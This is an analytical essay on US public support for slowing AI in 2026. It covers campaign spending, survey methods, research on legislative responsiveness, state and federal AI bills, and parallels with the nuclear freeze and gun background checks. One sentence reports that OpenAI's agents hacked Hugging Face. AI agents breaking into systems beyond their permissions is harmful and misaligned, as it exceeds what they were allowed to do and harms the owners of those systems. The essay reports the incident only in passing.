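The industry's side had the higher win rate. At least 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed reached Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But the Bloomberg report says many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI, so the win rate doesn't show that its support changed the results. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan reported.

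South Carolina was the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election, and its defeat there drew the strongest claims about AI's effect on votes. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and ran on a broad technology programme, including online protections for children and phone-free schools. Brad Carson, who leads Public First with a Republican colleague, told Politico that the result shows "being pro-data center can't help you".

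Graham's loss doesn't show that the AI industry's spending failed or that its source put voters off. The money arrived in the final weeks because she already looked vulnerable, and committees often spend most where their candidate is in trouble. Without a similar race in which the industry stayed out, nobody can tell whether Graham would have done better or worse than the 46.5% she received. The result does count against the strongest version of the industry's case, that $4.8 million could rescue a Republican in a state as conservative as South Carolina.

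The New York primary is more informative about AI's effect on votes, though it supports neither side's account. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI, lost to Lasher. Public First, which supported Bores, outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him, by almost two to one, so the spending totals don't explain his loss. Politico's description of him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers" omits this advantage. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about it could choose either candidate. Matters unrelated to AI, such as the candidates' records and endorsements, may have decided the race.

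Leading the Future still ended the campaign of the legislator most closely associated with a law it disliked. It spent about $8 million to do so, which may make other legislators more cautious. But its spending also led safety advocates to mobilise, and Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

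AI may be more likely to affect votes in primaries than in November. A Democrat choosing between two Democrats can't rely on the party label, and in many districts the primary decides who goes to Congress. Turnout is also lower, so a committed minority counts for more. TechCrunch reported that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought it could build name recognition there and shape candidates' approach to AI. It spent $27.38 million on them. No exit poll seems to have asked primary voters about AI, so a larger effect in primaries remains a reasonable guess.

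### Candidates on paper

Pollsters can find out how a candidate's position on AI affects votes by varying that position and seeing what people do. More often, they ask whether voters would be "more likely" or "less likely" to support a candidate who, say, wants to slow AI development. Campaign groups like this question because it usually produces large numbers, but those numbers are nearly always much larger than the real effect.

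Even if 60% of voters said a candidate's position on AI made them "more likely" to vote for that candidate and 15% said "less likely", few votes might change. In ABC's figures for how each party voted, Democrats are 34% of the electorate and 98% of them already voted Democratic. A Democratic candidate could therefore gain at most 0.7% of the electorate from them, however many say "more likely". Most Republicans will stay with their party, as they did over data centers. The most promising group is the 39% of independents who voted Republican, about 13% of all voters. If one in twenty of them switched because of AI, the margin would move by about 1.3 points.

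People also answer "more likely" to signal that they like the policy. Carol, who somewhat supports a pause, would probably give that answer. But she voted on grocery prices, and the question didn't require her to weigh a pause against them. It also left out the candidate's party and any opponent, who in a real campaign might attack the position or adopt it. Lasher and Bores both campaigned on AI safety, so voters could no longer use the issue to choose between them.

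A candidate-choice experiment deals with several of these faults. The researcher shows each person two invented candidates and assigns their features at random, including party, age, their position on taxes and their position on AI. The person then picks one, usually several times with new pairs. Because chance decides who supports a pause, those candidates are on average the same as the rest in every other respect. The effect of the position is

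Effect = P(chosen | supports a pause) − P(chosen | opposes a pause)

where P is the share of the time that people choose such a candidate. If people choose pause supporters 52% of the time and opponents 48%, the effect is 4 points. The researcher can calculate this separately for Republicans and Democrats, or for pairs from the same party, which would imitate a primary.

No published experiment seems to have varied a candidate's position on slowing AI. Blue Rose Research's video tests come closest, but they varied what people watched rather than a candidate's position.

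Even a well-designed experiment would probably overstate how much a candidate's position on AI affects an election, because everyone in the experiment reads the position, while many voters never learn it. If the position gains a candidate 4 points among people who know about it, and a fifth of voters know, it gains roughly 0.8 points in the election. People may also be less willing to act on an opinion than to state it in a survey, as Battiston and colleagues found when they offered people petitions.

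A campaign can increase the effect by telling more people about the position, which is one use of super PAC money. In the same example, increasing awareness from a fifth of voters to half would raise the effect from 0.8 to 2 points if the newly aware voters cared as much about AI as the others. They probably wouldn't, because the people who care most about AI are likely to have heard first.

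## Do legislators act on majority support when few voters press them?

A legislator could vote to slow AI because most constituents want it, even if hardly any of them would switch candidates over it. Research on other issues suggests that legislators follow majority opinion some of the time when few voters press them, and more often when an issue is prominent. On AI, they have partly followed it. By early December 2026, several states had passed safety and disclosure rules, but neither Congress nor any state appears to have enacted a limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

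### What happened to other majorities

Lax and Phillips (2009), in *Gay Rights in the States*, estimated each state's support for eight policies, including civil unions and laws against discrimination, and compared the estimates with the state's laws. National polls rarely interview enough people in a small state to show what its residents think, so Lax and Phillips modelled how opinion varied with demographic traits and state, then used census counts to produce the state estimates.

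The researchers called a state responsive if more public support made a law more likely, and its policy congruent if it matched what most residents wanted. A legislature that acts only once support reaches 65% is responsive but often not congruent. The states were highly responsive, especially on more salient policies. But even supermajority support sometimes failed to produce a law, particularly on economic fairness, according to the researchers' summary of the project, *Public opinion and policy responsiveness*.

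Lax and Phillips found the same pattern in a wider study, *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). It estimated state opinion on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, healthcare and education, and found that policy matched the majority only half the time. Salience was again one of the main influences on whether they matched. Hare and Monogan's *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. It also found that states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. That result is more encouraging for mandatory safety standards, which 86% supported in one September poll, than for a pause.

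Congress can ignore even a very widespread majority. *Gay Rights in Congress* (Krimmel, Lax and Phillips, 2016) examined 23 roll-call votes between 1993 and 2010. It found that constituents' preferences influenced white male Democrats, while black lawmakers and white female Democrats generally supported gay rights regardless of what their constituents preferred. It also reports that the Employment Non-Discrimination Act had majority support in every state and nearly every House district but had not passed both chambers.

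It is unclear whether these results imply that legislators would follow majority opinion on AI, because Lax and Phillips measured salience by how often The New York Times mentioned a policy. In September 2026, AI regulation was surely prominent by that measure, but it ranked near the bottom in Gallup's open question. If legislators react to the news, AI regulation should have fared better that autumn than its 1% in Gallup's poll suggests.

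*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) gives a reason to doubt that attention matters much. In 23 states, citizens can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. The paper compares 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 such laws in ten states with the referendum result in each legislator's own district. The two matched 66% of the time. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's vote, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators were no more likely to vote with their district when they held a competitive seat or when press attention was high.

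The findings may be compatible. Every law in Matsusaka's sample was contentious enough for opponents to gather signatures against it, so the sample probably contains few obscure laws, and attention may matter most in getting an issue out of obscurity. Legislative leaders also decide which bills get a vote, which a study of votes can't measure. Even so, his results suggest that electing legislators who already want AI slowed would do more than pressing those who don't. He also notes that early polls on ballot measures don't reliably predict the final vote. A pause with 68% support in September might have much less after a campaign against it.

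### Business, the rich and the quiet majority

The best-known case for thinking that ordinary majorities count for little is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 poll questions about proposed federal policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether each change happened within four years. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, and they recorded the positions of major interest groups. They combined the groups' positions like this:

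Alignment = ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1)

Here *F* is the number of groups in favour and *O* the number opposed, with a group that leans only somewhat either way counting as half. With three groups in favour and none opposed, the score is 1.39. If three groups then organise on the other side, the score falls to zero regardless of public opinion.

In a model that included public support, affluent people's preferences and interest groups, going from the lowest to the highest public support raised the chance of adoption by about three percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The equivalent figures were 76 points for affluent people's preferences and 56 for interest groups. Policy change was hard to get in general, and proposals that 80% of the public favoured were adopted only about 43% of the time.

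Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes affect policy. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reanalysed the same data and found that the two income groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page answered that getting what you want because the rich also want it is "democracy by coincidence". Their model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so party control, events and luck could account for much of the rest. The finding about organised groups is more useful for AI, since the critics mostly disputed the comparison between income groups.

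Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when voters aren't paying attention. He compared corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan with fights over executive pay. Takeover rules are technical and most voters never think about them, so legislators deferred to managers' expertise and managers tended to get the rules they wanted. When executive pay made voters angry, managers' influence shrank. These are case histories of a few countries, so they can't show how often business wins, but AI rules are at least as technical as takeover rules.

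V. O. Key offered a more hopeful view in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). He thought politicians worry about rousing latent opinion, so a senator may avoid an unpopular vote even if no constituent has called about it. But the senator's own beliefs or pressure from organised groups could lead to the same behaviour, which makes the influence of latent opinion hard to prove. Latent opinion should also be better at stopping unpopular actions than at producing popular laws, because an opponent can more easily attack a recorded vote than a bill that never came up.

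### What reaches a congressional office

Constituents can change legislators' votes by contacting them. In Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2015), constituents phoned a randomly chosen group of Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. Those legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it than legislators who got no calls.

Polls can also lead legislators to act on majority support if they measure opinion in the legislator's own district. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the district results to a random half of the state's House members. Members who saw the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Most AI polls are national, so a legislator can easily assume her district is different. Anyone with a large enough national sample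 could estimate support for a pause in each district, much as Lax and Phillips estimated state opinion on other issues.

Without that information, politicians often misjudge their constituents' views. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys in which 3,765 state-level politicians estimated their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. The researchers suspected that this was partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators.

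Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) that senior congressional staff also misjudged opinion in their own districts and states. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made less accurate estimates.

Aides do at least seem to know how voters rank AI. In the Punchbowl News survey, 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among voters' top three issues (7% of Democratic aides and 5% of Republican ones), while 18% chose immigration and 14% chose energy. Some of the aides who chose energy may have been thinking of data centers and electricity bills, and Republican aides chose it more than twice as often as Democratic ones (19% to 8%). The published slide gives no sample size, so small differences mean little.

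Those aides were about right, since few voters rank AI near the top of their priorities. But an aide can know that AI ranks low without knowing that two-thirds of the district think it is moving too fast. Nobody seems to have asked staff to estimate support for a slowdown. Their estimates would show whether Congress is misjudging the public or knowingly disregarding it.

Staff may have a different impression since the election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies on regulation, said concerns about AI had played a "seminal role". Both rely on an exit poll in which more than half of voters gave weight to AI and data centers, but that figure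 can't show how many votes changed. Legislators who believe they have a mandate may act on it anyway, so AI could affect legislation more than it affected the election.

There is little public evidence of how many people contact Congress about AI. One petition for the Sanders-Casar bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had 271 signatures by mid-September on Resistbot, a service that forwards people's messages to officials. This was one user's petition on one platform, so it is a poor guide to the total. Congressional offices log their calls and letters by subject, and we would know much more if a few offices shared their counts.

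Pressure from organised groups is easier to see than pressure from voters. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national set of AI rules, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants states to keep their own. After the election, according to Lau and colleagues, a business leaders' group called Leadership Now Project asked that the government have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Super PACs on each side also contribute money, though the two largest networks both favour building AI.

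### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most polls would have predicted this result.

Voters probably weren't the main cause of the moratorium's removal. The moratorium was a small part of a huge bill on taxes and Medicaid, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known it was there when she voted for the bill. The loudest opponents were governors, state attorneys general and state legislators from both parties, who stood to lose power, along with groups that campaign for children's safety online. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a shorter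 moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz. She then abandoned the deal and helped lead the effort to remove the provision.

Senators also agreed less than the margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, voting to keep the moratorium would have gained a senator nothing and given an opponent material for an attack ad, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Key's theory fits best here, because latent opinion can explain why the vote was 99 to 1 and not 60 to 40. Pressure from organised state officials better explains why the moratorium was at risk in the first place.

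Culpepper's theory explains this case less well. Few voters were following the issue, yet much of the industry lost. The industry faced organised opponents with easy access to senators, which managers seldom do when legislators write takeover rules. The vote did nothing to slow AI development, but it left the states free to try.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a statement that federal rules could override laws such as Colorado's. None of these is a statute, and EPIC contends that the president and the commission lack the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's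 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### State laws on frontier developers

CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, roughly one in nine. Only a few concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from California, where the same legislator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on frontier AI a year apart. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care that it didn't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

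National concern about AI was almost the same in both years, at 51% and 50% in Pew's polls, so public opinion can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The second bill required less, and one leading company supported it. Similarly, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's.

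In Utah, Republicans disagreed among themselves. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, wrote HB 286, which would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. This doesn't prove that the letter caused the defeat, but the letter is a more plausible cause than Utah's voters.

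Those voters didn't punish Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He had also written a popular-sounding law on social media data, and nothing published shows how many primary voters knew about HB 286. But the result suggests that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI and still win a primary.

In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the industry group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Opponents of regulation got much of what they wanted in Colorado. The state passed an AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a version based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version had lost many important safety and testing requirements.

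States have sometimes passed laws that most voters supported but few pressed for, usually when the law required disclosure and industry was divided or defeated in the legislature. The California and New York laws don't require a company to get permission before it trains a model, and writing reports costs little for a business with revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's main duties begin. The laws could slow a company indirectly if a published incident led customers or courts to object, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

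### A bill to pause AI

The most direct attempt to turn support for a pause into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House the next day. Casar's bill covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would extend well beyond the newest models.

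The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or release any that weren't already out. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* explains that companies would afterwards need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval before each release. Breaking the ban on superintelligence could bring up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished, adds that American policy would be to seek agreements preventing superintelligence worldwide. That partly addresses the concern of voters who would support a pause only if China paused too.

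Staffing an entire cabinet department could take years, and a hostile president could leave it unstaffed, so a pause of that kind might never end in practice.

The bill went to a committee in each chamber and stayed there. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. A week earlier, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) had judged the window for any action on AI before the midterms "essentially shut".

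Voter opposition can't explain the lack of progress, since the Data for Progress poll found 63% support even among Republicans. Lobbying also explains less than it first appears to, because several company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, were asking for more oversight, and employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The majority party disagreed with the sponsors and the president resisted regulation, which is enough to account for what happened. Matsusaka's finding about ideology predicts much the same.

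This isn't a fair test, though, because the sponsors introduced the bill less than six weeks before an election, when Congress passes little legislation. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The summer's incidents seem to have affected what legislators introduced. Days after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Legislative work on AI had begun before the incidents, though. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft on AI regulation in early June.

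### An accord without a penalty

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law enforces those promises.

Events best explain the accord's timing. It followed a summer of incidents and came six days after Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down. Trump had just told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, so he needed some other response. An election five weeks away may also have made a signing ceremony attractive, which is how latent opinion would be expected to influence politicians. The evidence can't separate this motive from the need to respond to events.

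It benefited companies that feared strict rules and gave those that had asked for binding rules less than they wanted. It does not require anyone to develop AI more slowly. The known slowdowns in 2026 happened because companies chose to pause some of their training after incidents.

### Congress since the election

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. Some of the new members want much more than disclosure. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Representative-elect William Lawrence, also of Michigan, campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause on AI development. Wiener, who wrote California's frontier bills, also won a House seat. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said a pause and a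 ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda on the first day.

The current Congress is still sitting, and it has left the main AI proposals unfinished.

| Proposal | What it could do to the pace of AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Stop advanced development until a new department has written rules, and ban superintelligence permanently | In committee in both chambers |
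| Human Control Over AI Act (Ro Khanna) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | Planned |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in July |
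| Limits on chip exports | Slow Chinese developers, not American ones | Under negotiation for the annual defence bill |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Shelley Moore Capito and others) | Change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data center costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it |

Changes to the FRONTIER Act show the election's effect. In June, the House draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July was narrower and would have barred new state duties on developers only in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

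On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version in which federal rules would set a minimum and states could go further. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, and that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

Public opinion on AI barely moved over those months, but Trahan's party won the House and she needed a Republican partner less. If the election explains the stronger bill, it does so mainly because it changed control of the House, and most of the votes behind that change were about Trump and prices.

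Other recent activity in Congress has different causes. A scandal involving Nvidia's sales to China added momentum to the push for chip limits. The Senate's 73 to 25 vote came six days after voters across the country rejected data centers in ballot measures, and constituents do bring up their electricity bills. But the bill's sponsors had already introduced it in September, and easier permits might help AI companies build by bringing power plants into service sooner.

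Committee politics also affects whether Congress acts. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess serious AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus gives the issue some members who will work on it even when voters aren't paying attention, but it can't pass legislation by itself.

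Any law that Trump opposes will need Republican votes. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to override a veto. Republican voters' support for caution would help a member who wanted to break with the president, and the 99 to 1 vote shows that Republicans will sometimes reject what the industry wants. But a pause is a much bigger step, and a member who voted for one would have little reason to expect a reward from voters who rank AI below prices and healthcare.

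The FRONTIER Act's emergency power looks more attainable, because the bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Even if the bill passed, the commerce secretary could suspend a developer's work only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so the power could stop a particular project without slowing AI development overall.

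## What became of other causes with wide support and low priority?

Other popular demands stalled in Congress before a pause on AI did. Most Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and most have long supported background checks for all gun buyers and action on climate change, but few based their votes on any of these issues. All three causes got less than their supporters asked for. The gun case also shows how much a majority in the polls can shrink when people vote on an actual law.

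### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 American peace groups were asking their own government to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that far more people would agree if the halt applied to the Soviet Union too. She proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons.

Polls supported her claim. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, reports that five polls from 1983 found an average of 72% for the freeze and 20% against, almost unchanged from six polls the year before. But a history textbook from Macmillan cites a 1982 poll with only 57% in favour.

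The freeze campaign was also well organised. It collected more than 2.3 million signatures, and in June 1982 between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York. By November 1983 the freeze had been endorsed by more than 370 city councils, at least one house of 23 state legislatures, most large churches and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of labour unions. But public attention didn't last. A week before the November 1982 elections, *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a broadcast of the television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, said that some people thought the freeze had "fizzled as a movement", and Wittner describes a rapid drop in media coverage after 1983.

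The nuclear freeze was on the ballot in autumn 1982 in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities.

None of the officially published state results on the nuclear freeze bound Washington to act. Oregon's measure required the governor to write to President Reagan, according to Matassa's *Oregon awaits the freeze* (1982). New Jersey's question, which Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints, also proposed spending the money saved on "human needs and tax reduction", so someone with no view on missiles could have voted yes for the tax cut.

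Congress had two competing nuclear freeze resolutions in 1982. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield called for an immediate halt, while Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner called for a freeze only at equal and much lower levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Jackson-Warner resolution let senators support "a freeze" while the United States went on building weapons. That summer, the House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes.

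On 4 May 1983, after 42 hours of debate, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The elections had helped, since CBS found that 55% of new House members favoured the freeze, compared with 49% of incumbents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982). But a six-point difference is too small to explain the change from a two-vote loss to a 129-vote win. The text had probably become easier to support. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarises it as asking negotiators both to pursue an immediate freeze and to decide "when and how" to achieve one. Reagan's supporters also added a clause that would cancel the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time, according to the NZPA-Reuter report *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* describes the measure as having "symbolic importance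 only".

On 31 October 1983 the Republican-majority Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a Kennedy amendment calling for a nuclear freeze (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze campaign throughout. In 1982 the White House set up a group from several departments to counter its influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, but an FBI report released the next year contradicted him. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan still won re-election. Opponents of the freeze and people with no opinion made up only 28% of respondents in the 1983 polls, so unless opinion had shifted a great deal, many of Reagan's voters must have supported the freeze.

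Historians disagree about whether the campaign failed. Wittner thinks it did much better than it seemed to. In April 1982, weeks after the resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983, as protests spread, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later said the White House had seen the freeze as a partisan threat that could affect the 1984 election. This is a good example of latent opinion, because officials were reacting to how people might vote.

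The evidence that the campaign changed what Reagan said is fairly strong, but the evidence that it produced the arms treaties of the late 1980s is weaker. The treaties depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, after the American campaign had lost momentum. Wittner argues that Western activists influenced Gorbachev too, and Gorbachev said so himself, but the failing Soviet economy gave him other reasons to want fewer missiles.

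### Background checks for gun buyers

Federal law already requires licensed dealers to check buyers' records. The popular proposal would extend these checks to private sales, including those at gun shows. *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2016) reports that support in Gallup polls for checks at gun shows rose from 83% in 1999 to 92% in 2012. A Stanford University polling summary reported 88% to 92% support for universal checks in June 2022.

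Broader questions about guns get a much closer result. In January 2013, Pew Research Center found 85% support for background checks on private and gun show sales. When it also asked whether it was more important to control gun ownership or to protect gun rights, 51% chose control and 45% chose rights.

Guns also ranked low as a priority, even just after a massacre. In January 2013, weeks after a gunman killed 20 children and six educators at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, gun control came 18th of 21 goals in Pew's survey, and 4% named guns in Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem. In May 2022 it came fifth of six issues in a Monmouth University poll about the midterms, reported by The Trace (2022), a news site that covers guns. The issue jumped in Gallup's ratings after the Uvalde school shooting that month but had dropped well back by the autumn.

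Gun rights supporters have been much better organised than gun control supporters. Kristin Goss, whose research Bouton and colleagues cite, estimated that all gun control groups together had 268,000 members in 2005. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun rights group, had about 4 million in 2004, roughly fifteen times as many.

On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, that would have required background checks on commercial gun sales, including at gun shows and online. It received 54 votes in favour and 46 against, six short of the 60 it needed (Congressional Record, 2013). The Senate rejected the same proposal in 2015 by 50 to 48 (The Durango Herald, 2015). In 2021 the House passed a bill extending checks to private sales, but it never got a Senate vote, according to *Polls consistently show high support for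 gun background checks* (Sherman, 2022).

Congress finally passed a gun law after the shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. The Senate approved it by 65 to 33 on 23 June 2022, the House approved it by 234 to 193 the next day, and President Biden signed it on 25 June, according to Ballotpedia's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022*. The law added to the background checks on buyers under 21 and clarified which sellers need a licence and therefore have to run checks. It didn't extend checks to every private sale. The Trace called it the first significant gun reform to get through the Senate in nearly three decades.

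Newtown was just as shocking as Uvalde, so shock alone can't explain why Congress passed a gun law in 2022 and not in 2013. A likelier reason is that the 2022 bill was narrower. California's governor similarly signed the milder of two AI safety bills.

### An intense minority

The usual explanation for the 2013 defeat is that gun owners vote on guns and most other people don't. Bouton and colleagues turned this into a model. Suppose a senator is deciding which side to take on a gun bill. The votes she puts at stake in each group are proportional to

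*n* × *k* × *a* × *s*

where *n* is the group's share of the electorate, *k* the share of the group who know how she voted, *a* how much they care about guns, and *s* how readily the group's members switch candidates.

Suppose 80% of voters want background checks, one in five of them knows how their legislator voted, and they give the issue a weight of 0.5. Their score is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. The other 20% oppose checks, four in five of them know how she voted, and they give the issue a weight of 1.5. Their score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.24. If both groups are equally ready to switch, the legislator has three times as many votes at stake among opponents, even though supporters outnumber them four to one. These numbers are invented, but they show that a majority can lose because few of its members know how their legislator voted, as well as because they care less about the issue.

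The model predicts that senators will move towards the gun lobby as an election approaches, because voters remember recent votes best. Republicans have no reason to move, since their party already agrees with the lobby. The researchers tested this on 19 Senate votes from 1995 to 2010 that the lobby group Gun Owners of America had marked as important. Senators within two years of an election were 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points more likely to vote the group's way than other senators. The change came entirely from Democrats who were not retiring, and only in states with a middling number of subscribers to the NRA's magazine. The model implies that Democrats in the most pro-gun states vote with the lobby throughout their terms.

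This is good evidence that fear of losing office affects politicians' votes on guns. It is less clear that the voters they feared were a minority. Pew's 51% to 45% split between gun control and gun rights suggests that the pro-gun side is the majority in some states, at least on that general question.

Fear among Democrats also can't explain the 2013 result. Five Democrats voted against the amendment, according to ProPublica's breakdown. Even if all five had switched, it would have failed with 59 votes. Of the 45 Republicans, 41 voted no. Party and the 60-vote rule explain more of the defeat than wavering Democrats do, though an intense minority may be one reason the Republican Party opposed the amendment. The Trace adds that the Senate gives extra weight to rural states, which tend to be conservative.

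The majority may also be less apathetic than the theory requires. *Overwhelming bipartisan support for universal background checks for gun purchases* (Civiqs, 2022) reported that 72% of registered voters strongly supported universal checks in a June 2022 poll for Daily Kos, a liberal website. Strong support is easy to declare, though, and may not affect how people vote. LSE (2015), a blog post from the London School of Economics, reported a survey that asked more directly whether people would consider voting for a candidate who disagreed with them on guns. They split almost evenly.

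### When the question was on the ballot

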